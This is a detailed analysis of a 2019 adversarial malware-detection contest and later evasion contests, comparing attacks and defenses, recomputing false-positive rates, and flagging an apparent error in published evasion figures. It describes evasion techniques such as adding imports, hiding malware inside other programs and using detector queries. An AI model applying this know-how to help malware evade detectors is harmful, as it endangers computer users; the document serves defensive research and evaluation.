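Running GRAMS on AME-AT with full access would help to decide between these explanations. A rate well above 44.3% would suggest that the gradients were usable and the older attacks too weak. If GRAMS stayed near 5.8% while a query-only search succeeded, masking would be the better explanation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly compares a query-based attack with several gradient-based ones to identify suspect image classifiers. Verwer and colleagues report neither test for AME-AT. Whatever the cause, its worst-case evasion rate on these files was at least 44.3%, and it could be higher because ENA may have evaded detection with files that GRAMS did not.

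## Defenses against unknown attacks and what their scores cost

The winners' detector had the best F1 score under the submitted attacks, while NNNN let the least malware through, and the organizers gave both first place. NNNN's low evasion rate came with more false positives, which Verwer and colleagues do not report. Its F1 scores imply that it flagged about 20% of harmless programs, compared with about 11% for the winners' detector.

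### The five submitted detectors

The winners submitted a network trained with topk+, the version of GRAMS that makes random jumps when its search gets stuck. The network's results appear under the name GRAMS.

RC chose randomly among several attack methods. If it chose a new one at each training step, the network trained on a wider range of altered records than a single search produces. If it chose among finished networks, an attacker could not know which one would classify a given file. The contest accepted one model file per entry, which fits the first reading better, though one file could hold several networks.

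The letters "AT" in the name of AME-AT, the attentive mixture of experts, probably stand for adversarial training.

Verwer and colleagues report that NNNN was about 200 times larger than NNWC, the other detector with non-negative weights. NNWC was probably tiny, because if it had been as large as the network in the organizers' code, which had seven million weights, NNNN would have needed 1.4 billion, far too many for 30,400 training files. The second team on ALFA-group's list of winners presumably built NNNN.

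### F1 with and without an attack

The table gives the F1 scores that Verwer and colleagues report. The first two rows are the organizers' reference detectors, which did not compete. The attackers had full access to the detector for rFGSM, BGA and Grosse's method, and no access for the attacks in the last four columns.

| Detector | Unaltered | rFGSM | BGA | Grosse | GRAMS | ENA | AGA | GwT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
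| Natural | 0.913 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.243 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| rFGSM-trained | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| GRAMS | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| NNWC | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| NNNN | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| RC | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.797 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
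| AME-AT | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.670 | 0.778 | 0.949 | 0.949 |

Some attacks raised a detector's F1. The GRAMS detector scored 0.905 on unaltered malware and 0.946 under AGA, because AGA's additions led it to catch the 8% of malware it would otherwise have missed. Once a detector catches all the malware, only false alarms keep its F1 below 1. NNNN had enough false alarms that its F1 was only 0.910 when it caught everything, which is below the 0.922 that the GRAMS detector scored under the most damaging submitted attack.

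Verwer and colleagues write that the GRAMS detector had the highest F1 scores overall. It led in only two of the eight columns, those for the GRAMS and ENA attacks, but unlike the other entries, it did not score badly in any column. AME-AT led on unaltered malware and under all three white-box attacks, and RC led under AGA and GwT.

### Three rankings and two winners

Which defense wins depends on the measure. In the next table, "all tests" includes unaltered malware, the white-box attacks and the submitted attacks.

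| Detector | Lowest F1, submitted attacks | Lowest F1, all tests | Highest evasion rate, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMS | 0.922 | 0.895 | 9.7% |
| NNWC | 0.917 | 0.880 | 10.8% |
| NNNN | 0.901 | 0.883 | 5.4% |
| RC | 0.797 | 0.797 | 27.2% |
| AME-AT | 0.670 | 0.670 | 44.3% |

GRAMS ranks first on both F1 measures. NNNN ranks first on evasion, with a highest evasion rate a little over half that of GRAMS. The two shared the prize, although NNNN ranks only third on F1 under the submitted attacks, behind GRAMS and NNWC. Verwer and colleagues cite NNNN's resilience to evasion as the reason, so the organizers must have given some weight to the last column.

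GRAMS comes first even when the strongest attack is excluded. The winning team supplied that attack, which did far more harm to RC and AME-AT than to GRAMS, the team's own detector. Under the other three attacks, the lowest F1 is 0.933 for GRAMS, 0.922 for NNWC, 0.921 for RC, 0.903 for NNNN and 0.778 for AME-AT.

The announced rules, which scored each detector against attacks the organizers chose, could have produced a different winner. Had the organizers chosen the three white-box attacks in the table, AME-AT would have won with 0.917, ahead of RC with 0.909 and GRAMS with 0.895. The blind attacks, which came from outside attackers, showed that AME-AT was the easiest of the five detectors to evade.

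The F1 scores support TU Delft's claim that its defense was the most robust against the competitors' attacks. TU Delft's similar claim about the organizers' held-back malware is hard to reconcile with the published results. In those results, AME-AT and RC have higher F1 scores than GRAMS on unaltered malware and under every white-box attack, and NNNN has lower evasion rates. The organizers may have run other tests that Verwer and colleagues do not report.

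### How many harmless files each detector flagged

Verwer and colleagues do not print false-positive rates, but their other figures determine them if the test set had equal numbers of malicious and benign files. As before, a detector with recall $r$ and F1 score $F_1$ then has a false-positive rate of

$$f = \frac{2r}{F_1} - 1 - r.$$

Every submitted detector caught nearly all the malware altered by AGA, so in that column $r = 1$ and the formula simplifies to $f = 2/F_1 - 2$. For NNNN, this gives $2/0.910 - 2$, or 19.8%.

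The column for unaltered malware provides a check. NNNN missed 5.4% of it, for a recall of 0.946, and had an F1 of 0.883. The full formula gives $1.892/0.883 - 1.946$, or 19.7%. The small difference comes from rounding in the published scores. All the false-positive figures below are calculated this way.

| Detector | False positives, from AGA column | False positives, from unaltered column | Benign files flagged, out of 3,800 |
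|---|---|---|---|
| NNNN | 19.8% | 19.7% | about 750 |
| NNWC | 13.7% | 13.5% | about 520 |
| GRAMS | 11.4% | 11.3% | about 430 |
| AME-AT | 10.7% | 10.8% | about 410 |
| RC | 9.9% | 9.9% | about 370 |

The evidence that the classes were equal is in ALFA-group's README, where the organizers' settings for scoring a detector specify a folder of benign files, a folder of malicious files and a single number of files to use, 3,800. The agreement between the columns does not confirm this, because they would also agree with half as many benign files as malicious ones, although the true rates would then be twice as high. The order of the detectors and the ratios between them are the same whatever the mix, so NNNN raised about 1.7 times as many false alarms as GRAMS in either case.

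The undefended network had a false-positive rate of about 10.8% by the same calculation. Adversarial training therefore raised the winners' false-positive rate only slightly, and did not raise that of RC or AME-AT. Non-negative weights raised NNNN's rate by about nine percentage points. NNNN missed 5.4% of unaltered malware, compared with 6.9% for the undefended network, so its entire loss of accuracy came from false alarms. Fleshman and colleagues' non-negative networks instead lost accuracy mainly by missing malware. Neither pattern is inherent in non-negative weights, because moving the threshold at which a detector flags a file trades one kind of error for the other.

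The threshold may also account for much of the difference between the two non-negative entries. Verwer and colleagues suggest that NNNN's size let it fine-tune its decision boundary. However, NNNN missed 5.4 percentage points less of the unaltered malware than NNWC but flagged about 6.1 points more of the benign files. The two error rates average 12.6% for NNNN and 12.2% for NNWC, so the larger network was no better at telling malware from harmless programs. NNWC might have matched NNNN's evasion rate by flagging files at a lower score.

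### An error in the printed evasion rates

The same arithmetic exposes a mistake in the evasion rates for the organizers' rFGSM-trained detector. Five of its rates in a row are identical to those of AME-AT, although the two detectors have very different F1 scores. Solving the formula for recall gives

$$r = \frac{F_1(1+f)}{2-F_1},$$

and the evasion rate is $1-r$. The F1 score of 0.948 under AGA puts this detector's false-positive rate at about 11.0%. The table compares the evasion rates this implies with the printed ones.

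| Attack | F1, rFGSM-trained | Implied evasion | Printed evasion | Printed evasion, AME-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 0.921 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| rFGSM | 0.918 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| BGA | 0.892 | 10.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Grosse | 0.604 | 52.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GRAMS | 0.519 | 61.1% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| ENA | 0.790 | 27.5% | 27.6% | 29.6% |

The rFGSM-trained detector's rates for BGA, Grosse's method and GRAMS cannot be right if its F1 scores are. Its rate for unaltered malware is also off by slightly more than rounding can explain. AME-AT's rates all fit its F1 scores, so somebody probably copied part of AME-AT's row into the row above. This does not affect the ranking of the entries, because the rFGSM-trained detector was only a reference.

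In the corrected figures, Grosse's method got about half of all malware past the rFGSM-trained detector, which strengthens the case that AME-AT resisted the attack by masking its gradients. The printed row makes both defenses look nearly immune to Grosse's method, and makes rFGSM training look almost as good as AME-AT.

The winners' results against their own detector suggested that an attacker loses a lot by not knowing the target. But their blind attack on the rFGSM-trained reference detector reached about 61.1%, close to the 61.7% that topkr achieved in the team's own tests with full access to an rFGSM-trained detector. The two detectors were trained separately, so the match could be partly luck, though it suggests that a weak defense may remain weak against an attacker who has never seen it.

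### A guarantee or fewer false alarms

Verwer and colleagues write that, despite the F1 scores, someone choosing a detector for real use might prefer NNNN for its guarantee, which adversarial training cannot match. Microsoft makes a similar argument for monotonic malware models.

Fleshman and colleagues also argue that adding material to a file is easy, and that attackers have little reason to do anything harder while it works. A detector immune to additions forces attackers to make more difficult changes, which is useful even if some of them can manage it.

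For NNNN itself, the guarantee remains unproven, because it depends on the design of an output layer that nobody has published.

NNNN's drawback is that it wrongly flags about one harmless program in five. These false alarms matter even more outside the contest, where harmless programs far outnumber malware. Whether NNNN's protection is worth the false alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss malware than to flag a harmless program. It also depends on the attacker, because better attacks raise the GRAMS detector's miss rate, while NNNN's stays at 5.4% if NNNN is monotone.

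On equal numbers of malicious and benign files, NNNN flags about 8.4 percentage points more of the benign ones. Dividing this by the difference in miss rates gives the number of false alarms that one missed piece of malware must outweigh for NNNN to be the better choice.

| What the attacker does | Missed by GRAMS | Missed by NNNN | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the malware unaltered | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.2 |
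| Uses Grosse's method with full access | 9.7% | 5.4% | 1.9 |
| Uses topkr with full access | 16.0%, in local tests | 5.4% | 0.8 |

The first row also covers the blind attacks, since none of them got more malware past the GRAMS detector than would have evaded it unmodified. The last row is less certain because the 16.0% comes from an earlier detector that the winners had trained for less time. All three break-even points rise as malware becomes rarer.

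Near the scores in this contest, a percentage point of missed malware lowers F1 about 1.2 times as much as a percentage point of false alarms. That is below the 1.9 in the middle row, which is why GRAMS beats NNNN on lowest F1 over all tests, by 0.895 to 0.883. This lead depends on which attacks the organizers ran. A white-box attack that got about 12% of malware past the GRAMS detector would erase it, and topkr got a larger share past the earlier version. Had the organizers run topkr with full access to every entry, NNNN might well have won on F1 too.

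A fairer comparison would measure how much malware each detector misses at the same false-positive rate. NNNN would keep its guarantee at any threshold. At GRAMS's false-positive rate of 11.4%, NNNN would flag fewer harmless programs but miss more than 5.4% of the malware. Verwer and colleagues give results at only one threshold per detector, so the size of that increase is unknown.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compared detectors across all thresholds. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 50%. They also ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, and measured the share of files for which every attack failed.

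Their first set of detectors used 40 features that an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce, such as the number of imported functions. No attack evaded either the monotone network or an ordinary one, but the monotone network's detection score was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network. In this test, the monotone restriction lowered the detection score by about 21 percentage points and added no measurable robustness. It also protected against attacks that nobody ran, but a test on 200 files cannot measure that protection.

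Gimenez and colleagues also tried adversarial training on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. About 95% of attacks failed, with no loss of detection. However, the altered files used in training apparently came from the same software package as the test attacks, so the result may not hold for other attacks. AME-AT also looked strong until it was tested against an attack not used in its training.

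The results with the 40 features suggest that choosing features that are hard to manipulate is another way to reduce the tradeoffs of robustness. Contestants did not have that option because they had only import features, and an attacker could add any of them.

Fleshman and colleagues propose keeping two detectors, an ordinary one and a non-negative one that takes over when there are signs of an attack. On the contest's data, this would limit NNNN's false alarms to periods of suspected attack. But the switch itself would have no guarantee against evasion, and an attacker who avoided triggering it would face only the ordinary detector.

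## How far the sample of files and teams carries the result

The contest's scores come from one collection of Windows programs and nine entries, apparently from at most eight teams. The collection includes only files on which virus scanners largely agreed, so the detectors would probably make more mistakes on ordinary files. The 3,800 malicious test files are enough to confirm the large differences between entries but not the smallest ones, such as the gap of about 15 files between the top two attacks under the official criterion.

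### The same files in 2018 and 2019

Al-Dujaili and colleagues took their malware from VirusShare, an online malware archive, and their benign programs from download sites. They labeled the files with VirusTotal, which runs each file through many commercial scanners. A file counted as malicious if more than half of the scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. This gave them 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign files, and they used 19,000 of each.

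The contest probably used the same 38,000 files, since its numbers of training and attack files match the 2018 split. Verwer and colleagues count 34,200 files, which is 38,000 minus the 3,800 benign test files that no entrant needed. The stronger evidence is that both papers report 22,761 different imported functions, since a new collection of programs would almost certainly have produced a different number. This is still an inference, because neither paper says the organizers reused the files.

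If the contest and the 2018 experiment drew their files from the same source, the contest is not an independent check on the experiment. The undefended network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware in 2018 and 6.9% in the contest, but these similar rates would then be poor evidence of how well it detects malware from other sources.

Reuse would also leave no malware for a separate test of the defenses, because the 15,200 training files and the attackers' 3,800 account for all 19,000 malicious files. ALFA-group's README mentions a malicious holdout set. The organizers could have drawn it from the 15,995 malicious files they left out in 2018 or used the attackers' 3,800 files again. If they used the attackers' files, a team that entered both tracks had copies of the malware used to test its own detector. Nothing suggests that the winners trained on these files, and their detector missed 8.0% of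 unaltered malware, a higher rate than three of the other four entries had.

Attackers may also have had an unusual advantage. The obvious data for training a practice model was the defenders' own training set. Outside a contest, an attacker would rarely have a security company's training files and its exact list of features. Records altered to fool a practice model may therefore have fooled the defenders' models more often than they would in a real attack.

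### Files that scanners disagreed about

If VirusTotal ran 70 scanners on a file, the file was labeled benign when none flagged it, labeled malicious when 36 or more did, and excluded when 1 to 35 did. The excluded files probably included new malware that most scanners did not yet recognize, programs bundled with advertising software, and harmless tools that resemble malware. Such files are hard for any detector to classify, especially one that uses only imports.

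Al-Dujaili and colleagues chose the high threshold to avoid labeling harmless files as malware. They do not report how many files they excluded, so nobody can calculate the effect on the error rates, but it could be large. For example, a detector that misses 8% of clear-cut malware and 40% of disputed malware would miss 14.4% overall if one malware file in five were disputed.

The labels also limit what a high score means. Each malicious file in the data was already detected by more than half of the scanners, so a network that catches 92% of them has mostly learned to reproduce the scanners' verdicts. The test contains no malware that most scanners miss, which is the kind a new detector would be most useful for catching.

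The malicious and benign files also came from different places. Download sites offer many installers, and installers made with the same tool tend to import the same functions. A network might learn to recognize the tool and treat it as a sign of a harmless program. It could then raise more false alarms on software that people get in other ways, such as programs a company writes for its own staff. Verwer and colleagues plot how often functions occur in each class and take the differences as support for their assumption that malware and harmless software use different functions. Some of those differences may instead reflect where the organizers found the files.

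### Old, new and nearly identical malware

Neither paper mentions the dates of the files, so the organizers probably split them at random. With a random split, a detector can be trained on a later version of some malware and tested on an earlier one. In real use, it has to classify programs that did not exist when it was trained. Incer and colleagues tested their monotone detector on files newer than its training data, and its detection rate fell sharply within about seven months.

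The contest's detectors may have aged better or worse than that. Aging would affect even a truly monotone detector. If NNNN started missing 30% of new malware instead of 5.4%, its worst-case evasion rate would also be 30%.

Near-duplicates may also have inflated the results. Malware authors often release many variants of one program, and two variants with different code can still import the same functions, which makes their records identical. Neither paper mentions removing duplicates. For example, if 30% of the test malware had a near-copy in the training data, and a detector caught 99% of those files and 89% of the rest, it would catch 92% overall but only 89% of unfamiliar malware.

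Near-duplicates could also make the detectors look more robust than they are. Adversarial training uses many altered versions of each malicious record. If a test record is nearly the same as a training record, the detector has already been trained on very similar alterations. Anyone with the data could check this by removing test records that differ from a training record by only a few bits and recalculating the evasion rates.

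### One malicious file in a thousand

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common malware is. If $\pi$ is the share of files that are malicious, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The winners' detector caught 92% of unaltered malware and, by the earlier estimate, flagged 11.4% of benign files. The table applies these rates to 100,000 files.

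| Malicious files | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 46,000 | 5,700 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,200 | 10,260 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 920 | 11,286 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 | 11,389 | 0.8% |

If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a person investigating every alarm would check about 125 files for each piece of malware found. With NNNN, the number would be about 210.

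For half of the alarms to be real at that rate, the winners' detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of its actual one. A company could reach 0.09% by raising the detector's threshold, but nobody knows how much malware the detector would still catch.

The contest's data also include too few benign files to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.09%, which would mean three or four false alarms on 3,800 files. If a detector raised four, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 0.03% to 0.27%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points would take nearly 100,000 benign files, about five times as many as the organizers had collected.

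### What 3,800 files can distinguish

The same kind of calculation applies to the evasion rates. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent files, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GRAMS evaded NNNN with 2.0% of files (about 76) and ENA with 1.6% (about 61). The margins of error are 0.45 and 0.40 percentage points. Both attacks had their lowest evasion rate against NNNN, so first place under the official criterion depended on a difference of about 15 files.

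Both attacks altered the same malware, so whether the difference is due to chance depends on how many files only one of them got through. The overlapping margins of error do not settle it. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if at least 40 of ENA's 61 files also got through with GRAMS, but not if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different files. Verwer and colleagues do not publish results for individual files. GRAMS was still clearly the stronger attack, since it got about 560 more files past AME-AT than ENA did, far more than chance could explain.

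In the defense track, the winners' detector led NNWC by 0.005 and NNNN by 0.021 on lowest F1 under the submitted attacks. With 3,800 files of each kind, the margin of error on each score is about 0.006, so chance could explain the lead over NNWC but not the lead over NNNN.

All these margins are too narrow if the malware includes many near-duplicates, because such files tend to get the same verdict. If the 3,800 files came in groups of ten that always got the same verdict, they would carry as much information as 380 independent files. The margin on the 2.0% would then be about 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.45.

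Variation from training may be larger than the sampling error. Grosse's method got 35.0% of malware past the organizers' rFGSM-trained detector in 2018, but about 52% past the rFGSM-trained detector in the contest. Sampling error accounts for only a percentage point or two on each figure. The two detectors may have trained for different lengths of time or started from different random weights. Each contest entry was a single trained model, so a second model trained in the same way might have scored quite differently.

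### How many teams, and how independent

Verwer and colleagues count nine teams, and the attacks and defenses also total nine. The winners submitted one attack and one defense, so unless some entries were joint, the nine entries came from at most eight teams. The organizers may have counted a team once for each track it entered, or one team may have joined without submitting anything.

RC may also have come from the winners, although Verwer and colleagues say the winning team picked two methods to submit, one for attack and one for defense. If the winners built RC, at most seven teams competed.

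The winners' attack was therefore tested against their own detector, and perhaps against a second one from the same team. Unlike the others, these tests were not blind. GRAMS would still win the attack track without them, because it also had the highest evasion rate against AME-AT, NNWC and NNNN.

The small number of entries matters more for the general conclusions. Verwer and colleagues write that it seems very difficult to alter malware so that it avoids detection, but add that solid conclusions need further study. Of the 20 pairings of an attack with a defense, ten involve AGA and GwT, two attacks of the same general type that failed against every defense. Another four pair GRAMS or ENA with NNWC or NNNN, where adding imports cannot help an attacker if the detectors are monotone. In the other six, a reasonably strong attack faced a defense that it could in principle evade. The attack clearly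 did better than unaltered malware in three of these six, and one of the three failures was the winners' attack on their own detector.

Other researchers cannot easily extend this sample because only the winners published their code. They cannot run AGA against a new detector, attack AME-AT with better methods, or check whether NNNN's output layer makes it monotone. According to ALFA-group's contest page, the organizers planned to invite the winners to submit a technical report or poster.

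### A single round without feedback

Entrants prepared their submissions without seeing how earlier versions had done against real opponents. The AGA and GwT teams could not see their records fail and then prepare new ones against a hardened network, and the AME-AT and RC teams could not respond to the records that evaded their defenses.

The organizers of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest on image classifiers, gave attackers and defenders far more feedback. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that it ran for more than three months and received over 3,000 submissions. The defense track had 352 participants, and the two attack tracks had 96 and 63. Teams could submit up to five times a day in each track, and the organizers tested each submission against the five best opponents so far. They updated those opponents in two development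 rounds, then held a final on 500 secret images. Only teams that released their code could enter the final scoring.

Attackers in that contest could also query the models, though they saw only the final decisions. In the malware contest, even two queries per file would have let the GRAMS team keep the original of each file whose altered version failed to evade detection. Its evasion rate would then have risen from 2.0% to at least 5.4% against NNNN, from 3.7% to at least 10.8% against NNWC, and from 4.7% to at least 8.0% against its own detector.

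Brendel and colleagues argue that attacks prepared without queries are much easier to defend against than attacks tailored to one model. Their results suggest that feedback helps attackers, since with 1,000 queries per image the winning attacks came much closer to white-box strength than the contest's starting attacks had. The winning defenses also improved substantially on the starting models under the contest's rules, but only a little of that improvement remained when the organizers attacked them with full access. Repeated rounds therefore can't replace white-box tests.

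Computing time would hardly have prevented more rounds in the malware contest. Brendel and colleagues estimated that fully testing 100 attacks on 100 image classifiers could take 925 days on one graphics processor, and had to eliminate weaker entries in stages to stay within budget. Running four sets of 3,800 records through five detectors takes only 76,000 classifications.

The larger contest also provides better evidence for Verwer and colleagues' advice to prepare attacks against a defended model. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the Adversarial Vision Challenge's track for attacks that could cause any wrong answer, found that attacks transferred better when prepared on adversarially trained practice models than on ordinary ones. However, they demonstrate this with a single image, and nobody has reported the same comparison for the malware contest's import records.

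## Tests on working files and deployed detectors

Attackers in the 2019 challenge only had to submit altered records. Two other contests, held in 2019 and 2020, required real Windows malware that still worked. In both, a Brazilian team got all 50 malicious files past every detector, including a network with non-negative weights and a system with a monotone component. These attackers could hide parts of the malware from the detectors, which the challenge's addition-only rule did not allow.

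### From an altered record back to a program

An altered record may describe a program that does not exist. Windows normally does not start a program if it cannot find a library or function on the program's import list. A program with an added import will therefore normally start only if the victim's computer has that library, in a version that contains the function. Many of the 22,761 functions in the contest's data probably belong to libraries that do not come with Windows. The contest allowed a record of all 1s, which lists every function as imported, but a program with that import list would start on almost no computer.

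*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), a paper on Android malware, makes the same general point that a record may evade a detector even if no one can build a working app to match it. Features can also depend on one another. In the Android data that Li and colleagues used, one group of features lists the permissions that an app's code uses. These follow from the app's calls and requested permissions, so an attacker cannot change them separately.

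Li and colleagues also checked whether altered apps still ran. They picked ten malicious apps at random, altered them with an attack that could add or remove features, and installed both versions in an Android emulator. Two apps did not run in either version, and the attack broke three of the other eight. With so few apps, the true share of working apps that the attack breaks could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The test also could not show whether the altered apps that ran had kept their malicious function.

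Tests on records can also understate what a real attacker can do. Incer and colleagues pointed out that a program's author can leave a function out of the import table and load it while the program runs. An attacker can also put the malware inside another program, so a detector that reads the file without running it gets the outer program's imports.

In the five-function example, malware A imports CreateFileW and WriteProcessMemory, and the monotone detector gives it 2 points. If the outer program imports only CreateFileW, the new file scores 0 and the detector labels it benign. The WriteProcessMemory entry in the record has changed from 1 to 0, so the new record is not in $S(x)$, the set of legal versions.

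The contest's evasion rates could therefore be too high for working files if some of the successful records don't correspond to working programs, or too low if hiding imports would have helped more malware evade detection.

### Five classes of malware at AICS 2019

The AICS 2019 contest also used records, but its organizers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory prepared the attacks and the entrants only defended. According to Li and colleagues, who won, the organizers ran Windows malware and recorded the system functions it called. The 106,428 features were single calls and sequences of two or three calls. The organizers replaced the function names with numbers, so entrants did not know which functions a feature stood for.

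Entrants trained models on 12,536 unaltered records, then classified 3,133 test records without knowing which had been altered. They assigned each record to one of five classes: virus, worm, trojan, packed malware or adware. The data included no benign files, so the contest could not measure false positives. A wrong answer was also less serious than a missed detection, because a detector that mistakes a worm for a trojan still flags it as malware.

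The organizers scored entries by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. They calculated it separately for altered and unaltered records and took the harmonic mean of the two. The winning entry, a combination of ten neural networks, had a macro F1 of 88.3% on unaltered records and 63.0% on altered ones.

After the organizers released the labels, Li and colleagues tested an undefended network, which scored 88.9% on unaltered records and 35.0% on altered ones. It still classified 63.5% of the altered records correctly. The largest class made up 69% of the training data, so a network could classify many records correctly while failing on the smaller classes.

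As in the 2019 challenge, hardened networks did much better than ordinary ones against attacks their designers had not seen. But the AICS winner lost 25 points under attack, while most attacks in the 2019 challenge evaded the submitted defenses less often than unaltered malware did. Li and colleagues attribute their result to not knowing what changes the attacker could make. Entrants in the 2019 challenge knew the addition-only rule and could train against the changes it allowed. The AICS contest also had five classes and less than half as much training data, so knowing the rule may not account for the whole difference.

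The first test set the AICS organizers released had negative values for some features. If the features were counts of calls, no real program could have produced those records. The organizers replaced the test set because the negative values would have shown entrants which records had been altered.

### Fifty programs and three known models

In August 2019, the month of the KDD workshop, the security company Endgame began a contest that required working files. The page *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which Elastic took over when the two companies combined, gives the rules. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and the complete code and parameters of three detectors. They earned a point each time an altered program evaded a detector and kept its original function, up to 150 points. The organizers checked that the programs still functioned by running them in a sandbox,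 an isolated system, and comparing their traces with those of the originals.

Two of the detectors were versions of MalConv, the network that reads a file's raw bytes. One was the ordinary version and the other had non-negative weights. The third was a collection of decision trees trained on the EMBER features, which include imports and many other properties of a file.

Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) report in *Shallow Security* that their team passed all 150 tests. The contest was still running when they wrote, and the organizers had reset the scoreboard several times because of problems with the sandbox. The team placed each piece of malware inside a new program and added material from harmless files. In one example, the non-negative network rated the original file malicious with 75% confidence and the altered version benign with 99% confidence.

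This is consistent with the proof that adding features cannot help a file evade a monotone detector. The proof covers only changes that keep all of a file's original features. The team's files no longer contained the original malware in the same form, so they could lack features that had counted against it.

Ceschin and colleagues also found that additions alone got some files past the non-negative network, which needs another explanation. The cause may be the padding that MalConv adds to short files, which Fleshman and colleagues had already identified as a gap in the protection. It may also be the output layer. Ceschin and colleagues write that MalConv has a softmax output for each class and that the non-negative version has the same structure. If that is accurate, non-negative weights were not enough to make the network monotone.

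The non-negative network was also a very poor detector. The organizers had set the thresholds so that each model caught all 50 original files, and Elastic acknowledges that both versions of MalConv flagged more than half of all harmless files as a result. Ceschin and colleagues ran the detectors on a clean installation of Windows:

| Files flagged | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | EMBER trees |
|---|---|---|---|
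| 448 clean Windows programs | 71.2% | 87.7% | 0.0% |
| 2,422 clean Windows libraries | 56.4% | 80.6% | 0.0% |
| Random sample of unpacked malware | 65.4% | 54.8% | 67.2% |

The non-negative network flagged clean Windows programs more often than it flagged malware, so its defeat is weak evidence against better monotone detectors, even NNNN, which has a false-positive rate of about 20%.

### Limits on false alarms and a check that failed

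The 2020 contest, which Microsoft supported, added a defense track with stricter conditions. Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) report in *Against All Odds* that a detector had to flag at most 1% of benign files, catch at least 90% of malware and decide within five seconds. Attackers again had to alter 50 malicious programs and keep them working. They could submit files to the detectors, but the detectors returned only "malicious" or "benign".

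About 60 people registered, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, but only two valid detectors came in. The organizers added a third, based on the EMBER features, and gave every attacker a copy. The results were as follows:

| Defense | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| PEberus, by Quiring and colleagues | 23% |
| needforspeed, by the Brazilian team | 58% |
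| EMBER-based baseline | 94% |

These rates are shares of the altered files that still worked, counted across all attackers, so they depend heavily on who took part. The Brazilian team also entered the attack track and got all 50 files past all three detectors. If the organizers had ranked each defense by the strongest attack against it, all three would have tied at a 100% evasion rate.

PEberus combined several detectors, including a monotone model that counted short byte patterns, and flagged a file if any detector did. The Brazilian team evaded PEberus by hiding the malicious content. Quiring and colleagues say their system could not detect such content because it examined files without running them, and they recommend adding a detector that observes a program's behavior. Another team added material from benign files and got nothing past PEberus.

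Both results fit the proof. However, PEberus also had separate checks for added material, and Quiring and colleagues do not report what each component caught, so the monotone model may have contributed a lot or very little.

Of the three detectors, needforspeed is the closest to those in the 2019 challenge. A team at the Federal University of Paraná (UFPR) built it from an earlier model whose features included the libraries and functions a program uses. The team also attacked all three detectors. It had received a copy of one of the other two, so PEberus was the only detector it attacked without a copy, and it could still submit files to PEberus and see the verdicts. It made 741 queries in total, or about 15 per file.

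CUJO AI reports that the team's altered files also contained many unused imports. The files kept working, which supports the 2019 challenge's assumption that imports can be added without breaking a program. This result does not show that every combination of imports is possible, since the team could choose ones that worked.

During the contest's last five days, a software error made the check for working files accept every altered file, even those that crashed. The organizers first declared another attacker the winner, then discovered the error and gave first place to the Brazilian team. The 2019 challenge had no such check, so nobody knows whether its ranking of attacks would have been the same with one.

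Quiring and colleagues observe that most attackers relied on expert knowledge of Windows files and did not search systematically for weaknesses in a model. This is perhaps the biggest difference from the 2019 challenge, where attackers worked with records and could do little except search. GRAMS may be a good search method but still be far from what a capable attacker would try first.

### Altered Android apps in 2025

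The more recent Robust Android Malware Detection Competition tested detectors on altered records in one track, altered working apps in another, and apps that had changed over time in a third. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organized it as part of ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI, with a final deadline of April 4, 2025. SaTML, a conference in Denmark, hosted the competition. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* gives the conference dates as April 9 to 11.

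All detectors had to keep their false-positive rate at or below 1%. In the records track, each app had up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features. The attacker knew these features, could query the detector without limit and received its confidence score each time. The attacker could change only a fixed number of features, whereas the 2019 challenge set no limit on additions.

The winning entry was DeepTrust, by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues. It arranges several neural networks in a sequence, each trained differently and at least one of them adversarially. The first network whose condition is met determines the result alone, or the last network does if no condition is met.

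The table gives results for the track with altered apps, taken from *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores.

| Detector | False positives | Malware caught, unaltered | Malware caught, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.2% | 35.8% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.9% |
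| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 3.8% |

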